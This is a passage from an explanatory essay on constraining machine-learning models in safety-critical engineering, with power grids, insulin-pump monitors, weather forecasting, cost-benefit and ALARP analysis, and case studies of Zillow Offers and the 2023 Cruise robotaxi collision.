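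The average and worst-case violations can move in opposite directions. On the 118-bus grid, the penalty raised the average generator violation from 0.7 to 3.0 megawatts but reduced the worst from 572 to 209. An engineer who compared only the averages would have rejected the network with the smaller worst case.

A penalty also mainly reduces violations of the limits it covers. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis tried simpler penalties that applied only to generator limits. On the 162-bus grid, two of these at least halved the worst generator violation, but the worst line overload stayed at about 1,200 megawatts. A third, which grew exponentially with the violation, reduced both.

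Using a network only well inside the range of its training data may work better than a penalty. Venzke and colleagues found that the worst cases lay at the edges of the range. They trained the networks on loads between 60 and 100 percent of the maximum. When they then restricted three of the grids to loads between 68 and 92 percent, every worst case fell by more than 80 percent. This method needs no physics in the training, but it needs examples from beyond the conditions in which the network will operate, which may be unavailable for rare and dangerous conditions.

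The DC version of the problem is only an approximation, because it treats all voltages as constant. A neural network could satisfy it perfectly and still choose outputs that lead to unsafe voltages. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) therefore used the full AC equations in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, on grids of up to 793 buses. They trained two versions of each network, both with penalties for breaking limits on the training examples. For the second version, they also calculated an upper bound on violations over the whole input range during training and penalised that bound.

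On the 793-bus grid, the extra penalty cut the bound on the worst voltage violation from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times. The figure of 53 is physically absurd and mostly reflects a loose calculation. In 5,000 test cases, the network trained without the extra penalty broke voltage limits by at most 0.01 of the nominal voltage, and the network trained with it broke them by up to 0.05. The penalty therefore made the network much easier to verify, but there is no sign that it made ordinary errors smaller. Giraud and colleagues concede that 0.35 might still be too high for widespread use. The bound did reach zero in a few places, such as the line limits on the 57-bus grid.

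Engineers can clamp a generator's output to its limits, but they can't do the same for voltages or line flows, which follow from the physics of the whole grid. Hard limits are therefore easiest to enforce on the quantities that a system controls directly.

### Insulin monitors under disturbed inputs

In *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022) studied safety monitors for automatic insulin pumps. A monitor reads the patient's blood glucose, the insulin still active in the body and the controller's latest command, and decides whether the command is unsafe. The researchers wrote 12 rules for unsafe commands, such as any command other than "stop insulin" when glucose is below 70. They trained each of two types of neural network both with and without a penalty for disagreeing with the rules, using simulations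 of 20 patient profiles and two controllers.

The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hazards that the monitor detects, and its maximum is 1. On undisturbed data, the scores were:

| Controller | Rules alone | Simple network | Simple network with rules | Network with memory | Network with memory and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAPS | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
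| Basal-Bolus | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The penalty improved the weaker network and made the stronger one worse. A likely reason is that the rules are inaccurate on their own, so matching their outputs more often helps only a network that is not much more accurate than they are.

The researchers then disturbed the inputs with random noise or deliberate attacks. An attacker who knows the network can calculate which small change to each input most increases the network's error. In one example, such a change switched the verdict from "unsafe" with 93 percent confidence to "safe" with 99.98 percent. The rules reduced the share of verdicts that changed under disturbance by up to 22 percent on average for noise and 54 percent for attacks.

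That share measures whether a monitor's verdicts are stable, not whether they are correct, so a monitor that always answered "safe" would score perfectly. But the networks trained with rules also had better F1 scores under disturbance, and the network with memory and rules was the best monitor on both systems under attack. The penalty therefore made the monitors more robust, although Zhou and colleagues overstate the result when they write that it did not sacrifice accuracy. They also compared it only with unprotected networks, and not with networks trained on examples of such attacks, which is the most common defence.

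### Record-breaking heat

Weather forecasting provides a much larger test of knowledge on unfamiliar inputs, but the test compares two kinds of forecasting system, not one model with and without a constraint. Physics-based systems solve equations for the atmosphere on supercomputers. Learned systems are neural networks trained on decades of past weather, and they produce a forecast in minutes on one graphics processor. Most learned systems still benefit from physics, because they start from an estimate of the current atmosphere that a physics-based system prepares.

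Learned weather models now often have better average scores. Record-breaking weather is a harder test because, by definition, it has never happened in that place before. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), the results of studies of extremes seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2026 that learned models are worse at predicting record heat, cold and wind, whereas Olivetti and Messori found in 2024 that they are marginally better on the most extreme 5 percent of heat and wind events.

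Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, attribute the apparent advantage of physics-based systems in forecasting records to the way most earlier studies compared the forecasts. Suppose the local record is 40 °C, and tomorrow has an 80 percent chance of reaching 34 °C and a 20 percent chance of reaching 42 °C. A model trained to minimise squared error forecasts the average, 35.6 °C, so it never forecasts a record. A single run of a physics-based system forecasts either 34 °C or 42 °C, so it sometimes forecasts a record. Evaluators who look only at days when the record was broken will prefer the physics-based system, because they leave out its false alarms.

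To avoid this problem, Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. They used land temperatures from 2022 and counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and time of day. They scored the physics-based system, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with and without a standard statistical correction.

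| System | Average error, 3 days ahead | Error in the probability of a record, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | baseline | baseline | 39 to 45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% lower | 14% lower | 9 to 16% |
| GenCast (learned) | 17% lower | 21% lower | 11 to 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 25% lower | 24% lower | 9 to 17% |

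Every physics-based forecast made three and a half days before 19 July 2022 underestimated London's temperature that day. Over the year, records occurred 48 percent more often than the uncorrected physics-based ensemble predicted, while WeatherNext 2 predicted nearly the right number.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) also favours learned models. It uses a score designed to compare single forecasts fairly, and finds that the learned models GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at thresholds for records. The settings included wind, pressure and precipitation as well as temperature.

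On balance, this evidence counts against the claim that learned models fail on extremes because they lack physical equations, but it does not show that they can handle anything new. Wessel and colleagues tested only heat in a single year. A local record may also be ordinary elsewhere. A temperature of 40 °C is extraordinary in London but not in Seville, so a model trained on global data has seen many such days. When a chemical plant enters an unfamiliar state, a learned model may have no comparable examples from elsewhere to draw on.

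### Physics-informed networks that train badly

A correct equation helps little if training cannot find a network that obeys it. In 2021 Krishnapriyan and colleagues showed that this happens on simple problems such as the convection equation, which describes a shape carried along at a constant speed. Physics-informed networks learned the solution for low speeds but failed for higher ones, even though networks of the same size can represent those solutions. The researchers concluded that the penalty for violating the equation makes the total error very hard to minimise.

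A rotor at rest at its equilibrium angle satisfies the generator equation exactly, because both derivatives are zero and the grid's pull balances the driving power. A network could therefore predict that the rotor starts at the correct angle, moves quickly to equilibrium and stays there. This prediction would violate the equation only during the brief initial move, so its average penalty could be small even though it was wrong nearly everywhere. A small penalty is weak evidence that a prediction is correct, so engineers also need measurements or a conventional solution to check the prediction against.

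Krishnapriyan and colleagues proposed two remedies. Engineers can start with an easy version of the equation, such as one with a low speed, and make it harder during training, or train on one short stretch of time after another. These remedies reduced the error by a factor of ten to a hundred in some cases. Kang and colleagues describe another diagnosis from 2021, in which Wang, Yu and Perdikaris found that the physics penalty and the data can affect training very unequally. Their remedy is to adjust the weight given to each during training. These methods make physics-informed training more reliable, but each adds settings that engineers have to choose.

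### Weak baselines

Some reported gains from machine learning come from comparing it with a poor alternative. In 2024, McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 76 articles that claimed machine learning solved fluid equations better than a standard numerical method. They judged that 60 had used a weak baseline, such as a standard method slower than the best one available at the same accuracy. Their review concerned the speed of solvers rather than safety, but the problem is general.

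The weather study shows how much the choice of baseline matters. WeatherNext 2 reduced the average error by 25 percent compared with the uncorrected physics-based ensemble. Statistical correction alone reduced the ensemble's error by 14 percent, so WeatherNext 2's advantage over the corrected ensemble was about 13 percent. GenCast's advantage over the corrected ensemble was less than 4 percent.

The appropriate baseline for a constraint is the simplest other way to prevent the same failure. A penalty that reduces the worst generator violation from 572 to 209 megawatts looks less impressive beside a clamp that reduces it to zero. A fair comparison would also account for the power that another generator must supply to make up for the clamped output.

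### Hard constraints that did no better than soft ones

In 2017 Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua found a practical way to impose hard constraints while training networks to estimate human poses. This did not work better than penalties, although they had expected it to.

In later studies, the benefit of added knowledge depends on what was measured. In the road-event study by Giunchiglia and colleagues, penalties improved accuracy slightly, but only a correction step stopped the detectors from breaking rules. In the generator study, added knowledge improved estimates of inertia but worsened those of damping. Hard constraints therefore have no general advantage in accuracy, and the usual reason to use them in a safety-critical system is the guarantee that the constraints hold.

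### Hazards without a formula

These constraints all concern measurable quantities, such as power, voltage or glucose. Many hazards can't be described this way, and pedestrians are the standard example. A rule that defines a pedestrian as an upright figure with two legs misses a person in a wheelchair, a child crouching behind a ball and someone carrying a mattress. A longer rule would cover more cases but still miss some.

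The effect of this gap on the failure rate is easy to calculate. Let *r* be the rate of dangerous failures without constraints, *k* the share of those failures that the constraints eliminate, and *w* the rate of new dangerous failures that the constraints cause. The remaining rate is

(1 − *k*)*r* + *w*.

Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, so *r* is 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the constraints eliminate 90 percent of these failures and cause no new ones, the rate falls to 10⁻⁶ per hour. This tenfold improvement corresponds to one safety integrity level. To reach the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the constraints would have to eliminate 99.99 percent of the failures.

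Engineers rarely know *k*, but they can estimate it by counting how many past failures the constraints would have prevented. The estimate will be too high if they wrote the constraints after studying those same failures. It also cannot account for kinds of failure that have not happened yet.

### When the constraint is wrong

A constraint can also be correct only under certain conditions. In a sealed vessel, pressure does not fall as the temperature rises, but it can once a relief valve opens. For example, the pressure might be 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 bar at three rising temperatures, then drop to 0.9 bar at a fourth, higher one because the valve has opened.

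| | Lowest temperature | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pressure (bar) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Fit with a hard constraint | 1.0 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Fit with a soft constraint, weight 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.775 | 0.925 |

The constraint is false only for the last step, but enforcing it as a hard constraint also makes the third value wrong. The hard-constrained model cannot represent the drop, so its best fit averages the three highest temperatures. If an alarm sounds at 1.5 bar, only the soft-constrained model detects the pressure peak. More data would not help the hard-constrained model, because no sequence that obeys the constraint is close to the true values.

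The road-event rule that only pedestrians and cyclists can cross the road has a similar weakness. When a deer crosses, a correction step must either label it a pedestrian or cyclist, or delete the label "crossing". Mislabelling the deer is harmless if the car brakes anyway, but deleting "crossing" could cause a crash that the car might have avoided using the detector's original output.

Engineers can reduce this danger by stating when a constraint applies, for example "while the relief valve is closed". The model then needs a reliable signal from the valve. Engineers can also record how often a correction step changes an output and by how much. Frequent large corrections mean the model or the constraint is wrong, and a system that makes them without reporting them hides the problem.

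### Finding the cause of lost accuracy

When a constraint lowers measured accuracy, the fault may lie in the constraint, the labels or the model. Geometry helps to separate these causes when the permitted outputs form a convex set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two permitted outputs is also permitted. If the true output is in this set, moving a prediction to the nearest permitted output never takes it farther from the truth. For a battery limited to 4.2 volts, lowering a prediction of 4.5 volts to 4.2 reduces the error whenever the true voltage is 4.2 or less. So if the correction increases the measured error on an example, that example's label must break the constraint.

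Engineers can then proceed in four steps:

1. **Check the labels against the constraint.** Any label that breaks it by more than the measurement error shows that either the label or the constraint is wrong.
2. **Go back to the original evidence for those examples.** The road-event labels that had an object moving both towards the car and away from it were plainly the annotators' mistake. A maintenance log that shows an open relief valve would instead put the fault in the constraint.
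3. **If the labels obey the constraint, examine the model.** Engineers can calculate the best fit that the constraint allows, as in the vessel example. If it is accurate and the trained model is not, the model's structure or its training is at fault. In the road-event study every label obeyed the rules, yet the simplest correction lowered accuracy. (Sets of labels are not convex, so the geometric fact does not apply to them.) A better way of choosing which labels to change solved the problem.
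4. **Test both models on data from a different setting.** The unconstrained model may have been accurate for a reason that does not carry over.

The fourth step is especially important for rules that compare two inputs, such as Kumar's shaking rule, which made the Christchurch models much less accurate. The labels can hardly contradict such a rule directly, because two sites almost never differ in shaking alone. If the constrained models did better than the others on a second earthquake, the accuracy they lost on Christchurch probably came from a local pattern. If they did worse again, the rule or the way of enforcing it would need to be re-examined.

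Sometimes the labels are accurate but don't measure the risk the model is meant to predict. In the pneumonia data, for example, the outcomes for asthma patients reflected the extra care they received. Correcting the model in such cases can make it safer even if its measured accuracy falls.

The first step can also explain the result for the insulin monitors. The rules alone scored only 0.56 and 0.73, so they often disagreed with the labels. The rules described commands that might lead to a hazard, while the labels recorded whether one followed within a certain time. A risky command doesn't always cause harm, so the rules are reasonable warnings but poor predictions. A penalty that treats them as predictions pushes a good monitor toward wrong predictions.

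### What partial specifications still remove

Engineers who favour constraints can reply that a specification doesn't have to cover every hazard to be useful. A correction step can enforce all of the road-event rules even though none of them defines a pedestrian. A rule about stop arms could have prevented many of Waymo's school-bus violations. Removing a known class of failure also matters because such failures can recur in every vehicle with the same software until someone fixes it.

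Some rules also don't need the missing definition, like the factory robot's rule to stop before any obstacle. On a road, that rule would cover people in wheelchairs, deer and fallen mattresses if a sensor detects them, but the car would also have to slow down for a plastic bag.

Adding rules to a model can remove the failures that the rules describe, but assessors still need evidence about the others. Excluding some kinds of failure does not by itself shorten the failure-free test required, though it can raise the assessor's confidence before the test. In the conservative calculation for self-driving cars, raising that confidence from 50 to 80 percent shortens the required test by almost half. Whether the rules justify such an increase depends on *k*, the share of dangerous failures that they eliminate. If most of a car's dangerous failures are missed pedestrians, a proof that it never labels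 a traffic light both red and green should barely raise the assessor's confidence.

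## When the cost of failure justifies the constraint

A constraint that prevents only some of a model's dangerous failures can still be worth adding if those failures would do more harm than the constraint. A missed hazard can kill people, destroy equipment and stop production for months. The constraint's drawbacks are smaller but more certain. A cautious rule stops the plant on some days when nothing would have gone wrong, and it can make the model less accurate, as the shaking rule did in Christchurch. Engineers also have to write the rule, verify it and repeat the check after every retraining, which may delay the model's use.

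### Spurious trips

A spurious trip happens when a protective function acts although there is no danger. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* distinguishes it from a spurious operation, where a single component acts without cause, and a spurious shutdown, where the process itself stops. A spurious trip can result from a fault inside the equipment or from a false demand, such as a fire detector reacting to reflected sunlight. A false alarm from a learned model is also a false demand.

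IEC 61508 counts unnecessary shutdowns as safe failures because a stopped plant is usually safe. But the plant still loses production, stopping and starting strains the equipment, and operators lose confidence in a system that keeps raising false alarms. Restarting a plant is also dangerous. Sometimes the false action is itself the hazard, as when an airbag inflates without a crash while the car is moving.

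Redundancy, a common way to prevent missed hazards, can make spurious trips more frequent. Suppose a pressure sensor misses 1 percent of dangerous pressures and raises a false alarm once in ten years. Suppose also that sensors fail independently and engineers repair a faulty one within eight hours.

| Arrangement | Dangerous pressures missed | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | once in 10 years |
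| Three sensors, any one can stop the plant | 0.0001% | once in 3.3 years |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.03% | once in 18,000 years |

Two-out-of-three voting improves both figures, but the last entry assumes that the sensors raise false alarms independently. If 5 percent of false alarms have a cause that affects all three sensors, such as a lightning strike, the plant trips spuriously about once every 200 years.

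Since SILs don't cover spurious trips, industry grades them separately. According to The Petro Solutions' *What is the Spurious Trip?*, IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, requires engineers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for each protective function. It does not specify how to weigh that rate against safety. Risknowlogy's *Spurious Trip Level (STL)* describes a scale that the consultancy created for this purpose. Each higher level cuts the permitted probability of a spurious trip by a factor of ten, and each company chooses the level it requires based on what a trip would cost. In one example, level 1 applies to trips that cost 100,000 to 500,000 euros and level 6 to those that cost 20 to 50 million.

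### The break-even cost of an accident

In the invented chemical plant, a hazard arises 0.2 times a year. Suppose that the model also checks 100 harmless situations a year and that each false alarm costs 20,000 euros. Engineers can choose between two versions of the model:

| | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards missed | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Harmless situations that raise a false alarm | 1% | 5% |
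| Expected accidents a year | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Expected false alarms a year | 1 | 5 |
| Expected cost of false alarms a year | 20,000 euros | 100,000 euros |

The constraint costs an extra 80,000 euros a year in false alarms and prevents 0.0008 accidents a year, which is 100 million euros per accident prevented. The constrained model has the lower expected cost only if an accident costs more than that.

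An explosion in this plant costs 50 million euros. At that cost, the unconstrained model is cheaper on average, at 70,000 euros a year against 110,000 for the constrained model. But the operator also set a limit of 5,000 euros a year on explosion losses. Average explosion losses are ten times that limit with the unconstrained model and twice the limit with the constrained one, so the plant needs a backup with either model.

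The break-even accident cost is sensitive to its inputs. If a false alarm cost only 2,000 euros, the break-even cost would fall to 10 million euros. If the hazard arose once in 50 years instead of once in five, the break-even cost would rise to a billion. Spending 400,000 euros to develop a constraint that lasts ten years would add 40,000 euros a year and raise the break-even cost to 150 million.

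The constrained model causes four more shutdowns a year, each followed by a restart. If more than one in 5,000 of these restarts led to an accident as bad as the one the model guards against, the constraint would cause more accidents than it prevented.

Delay can have a similar effect. Suppose human operators do the job now and miss 5 percent of hazards. Waiting a year for the constrained model, instead of installing the unconstrained one now, adds 0.009 expected accidents, about as many as the constraint would prevent in 11 years. If the unconstrained model is safe enough to use at all, it would be better to install it now and add the constraint later.

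The comparison also leaves out the option of simply lowering the unconstrained model's alarm threshold. Most classifiers raise an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold, so engineers could adjust it until this model, too, raised five false alarms a year. If it then missed only 0.1 percent of hazards, the constraint would have added nothing except perhaps a guarantee for a particular kind of input. Showing at 95 percent confidence that a miss rate is no higher than 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 simulated hazards without a miss.

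### Limits on risk to life

If the explosion could kill people, the operator cannot choose a model on expected cost alone. Suppose a regulator tolerates one fatal explosion in 2,000 years at a plant of this kind. The plant would have one in 1,000 years with the unconstrained model and one in 5,000 with the constrained model. The operator must use the constrained model or find another safeguard, even though the unconstrained model costs 40,000 euros a year less.

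Under the *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, a company cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk or avoid a statutory duty. It also cannot use one to avoid established good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective.

When the risk is tolerable, the company must still reduce it as far as is "reasonably practicable". The courts, notably in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* in 1949, have held that a company may reject a practicable safety measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. In HSE's version of the test, the company divides the cost of the measure by the value of the harm it prevents, and may reject the measure only if the result exceeds a number called the disproportion factor.

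No formula gives this factor. HSE reports rules of thumb from its evidence to the 1987 Sizewell B inquiry: a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The checklist applies the test to a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The explosion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, and the plant will run for 25 years. With a value of about £1.34 million for each death prevented, at 2003 prices, eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. Multiplying by 10 gives about £93,000, the most the company might reasonably have to spend. The sum is small for 20 lives because the explosion has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening before the plant closes.

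The test can reverse the result of an ordinary cost comparison. Suppose that an explosion in the invented plant does 50 million euros of damage to the plant and harm to people valued at 40 million. The total is below 100 million, so the constraint fails the break-even test. HSE, however, treats the company's own savings as a reduction in the cost of the measure:

- The false alarms cost 80,000 euros a year, and the company saves 0.0008 × 50 million = 40,000 euros in expected damage, so the net cost is 40,000 euros.
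- The harm prevented is worth 0.0008 × 40 million = 32,000 euros a year.

The ratio is 1.25, below all the rules of thumb, so the company would probably have to adopt the constraint. With *D* for the disproportion factor, *P* for the damage to the plant and *H* for the value of the harm to people, the general condition is

*P* + *D* × *H* ≥ 100 million euros.

At a factor of 10, harm valued at 5 million euros would be enough.

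The article *ALARP* ("as low as reasonably practicable") describes how the principle conflicts with conventional cost-benefit analysis, which recommends a safety measure only if it costs no more than the benefit it brings. An economist can object that money spent beyond that point might prevent more deaths elsewhere. One reply is that nobody knows the frequency and severity of rare accidents precisely. HSE notes that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. With that much uncertainty, a ratio of 1.25 between cost and benefit barely distinguishes a good measure from a bad one, and the gross disproportion test resolves the doubt in favour of safety.

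### Zillow's home-buying business

The American property company Zillow closed its home-buying business, Zillow Offers, in 2021. No one was hurt, but the case shows how large a loss can be when a company acts on a model's forecasts at scale. Zillow Offers bought homes, renovated them and resold them. It set its offers with a pricing algorithm and the help of human analysts.

Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It wrote down its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get, and it forecast another $240 to $265 million of losses for the following quarter (Zillow Group, 2021). It announced that it would close Zillow Offers, its home-buying business, and cut about a quarter of its staff. The segment that contained Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax that year, according to Zillow Group's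 annual results.

The company blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices and said the business would have needed too much capital to become consistently profitable (ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*). Investors who sued gave a different account, which a district court summarised in an order that Zillow Group (2026) filed with the US Supreme Court. They allege that Zillow fell behind its competitors and started "Project Ketchup", in which managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7 percent. Purchases then more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow also cut what it paid contractors, many of whom turned work down, so unrenovated homes piled up. The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true, but they have allowed the investors to sue as a group. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision on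 5 October 2026, according to WLF's *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026).

A rule that no offer may exceed the algorithm's price would have stopped the alleged increases only if it applied to the final offer. Building it into the model would have achieved nothing, because the managers changed the price afterwards. The rule also would not have helped if the forecast itself was too high, which is the failure Zillow described.

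The record does not show how much each cause contributed. The write-down was about $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter. Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the maximum alleged increase of 7 percent would be about $28,000 per home. The alleged increases could therefore account for most of the write-down if nearly every home had received the maximum, but the court's summary does not give the average increase or the number of homes that received one.

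A limit on purchases would have reduced the loss under either explanation. If Zillow had bought only as many homes as it sold that quarter, the same loss per home would have produced a write-down of about $95 million. Such a limit requires no theory of house prices, which follow no law as firm as the conservation of mass. But it would have conflicted with the company's target of buying 5,000 homes a month, and that conflict, rather than the difficulty of specifying the limit, was probably the obstacle.

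### Cruise after the October 2023 collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary. The engineering firm Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked her before the impact (Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision, and the taxi drove on to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at 7.7 miles an hour. The software had also failed to detect that the taxi was already in the kerbside lane (Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*).

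California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. By Cruise's account, one reason was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut almost a quarter of its workforce.

Cruise lost $2.7 billion in 2023, according to Smart Cities Dive's report on GM's results. Most of that year came before the collision, so the figure reflects the cost of the business rather than the accident. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi work, citing the time and resources needed to expand it (GM, 2024). The decision led to charges of $0.5 billion (GM, 2025).

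The rule "after any collision, stay stopped until someone has checked around and under the car" would have prevented the dragging. It does not depend on the type of impact, so the misclassification would not have mattered. Cruise's software apparently did have a suitable response to a frontal impact, an emergency stop, but used it only when it recognised the impact as frontal. The drawback of the simpler rule is that a car that stops after every scrape blocks traffic and could be hit on a fast road. The check also has to be able to find someone the car's sensors miss. The pedestrian had fallen out of view of the car's laser sensor, and a remote assistant relying on the car's sensors might have missed her too.

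On the facts that Exponent reported, no driving rule could have prevented the first impact once the pedestrian was thrown in front of the car. Nor would a driving rule have made Cruise's staff tell regulators about the dragging, and the public record does not show whether Cruise would have kept its permits if they had disclosed it. Koopman (2024) based his analysis of the crash on two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The technical report is redacted. The other was written by a law firm that has both Cruise and GM as clients, and Smith (2024) notes that it contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of GM's later loss a rule against moving would have prevented.

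### Who pays for failure and who pays for prevention

In the invented plant, the operator pays for all the false alarms but may not pay for all the damage from an explosion. The constraint costs it 80,000 euros a year and saves it 40,000 in expected damage to the plant. The other 32,000 euros of benefit go to workers and neighbours. With the constraint, the operator would lose 40,000 euros a year if it owed them no compensation, and 8,000 if it had to compensate them in full. Liability alone would therefore not persuade it to adopt the constraint, and only the regulator's rule would. Liability is weaker still when a company cannot pay. An operator with assets of 30 million euros cannot cover a loss of 90 million, and the rest falls on victims, insurers or taxpayers.

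A developer that sells the model to the plant has even less reason to add the constraint, because it pays for the engineering but bears none of the cost of an explosion unless a contract or a court makes it. The operator may be willing to pay more for a constrained model, but it usually knows less than the developer about how often the unconstrained one fails.

Preventive measures can also shift a burden onto the public. HSE counts the harm a measure prevents to anyone, but the only costs it counts are what the company itself spends or loses. By that method, a rule that kept a robotaxi stopped in its lane after every scrape would appear to cost little, because the calculation leaves out the delay to drivers stuck behind it.

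The actual losses were spread just as unevenly. Zillow's shareholders bore the write-downs and about a quarter of its employees lost their jobs, while the homeowners it had overpaid benefited. GM and its shareholders bore most of the financial loss at Cruise, but the car seriously injured a pedestrian who had no say in its design.
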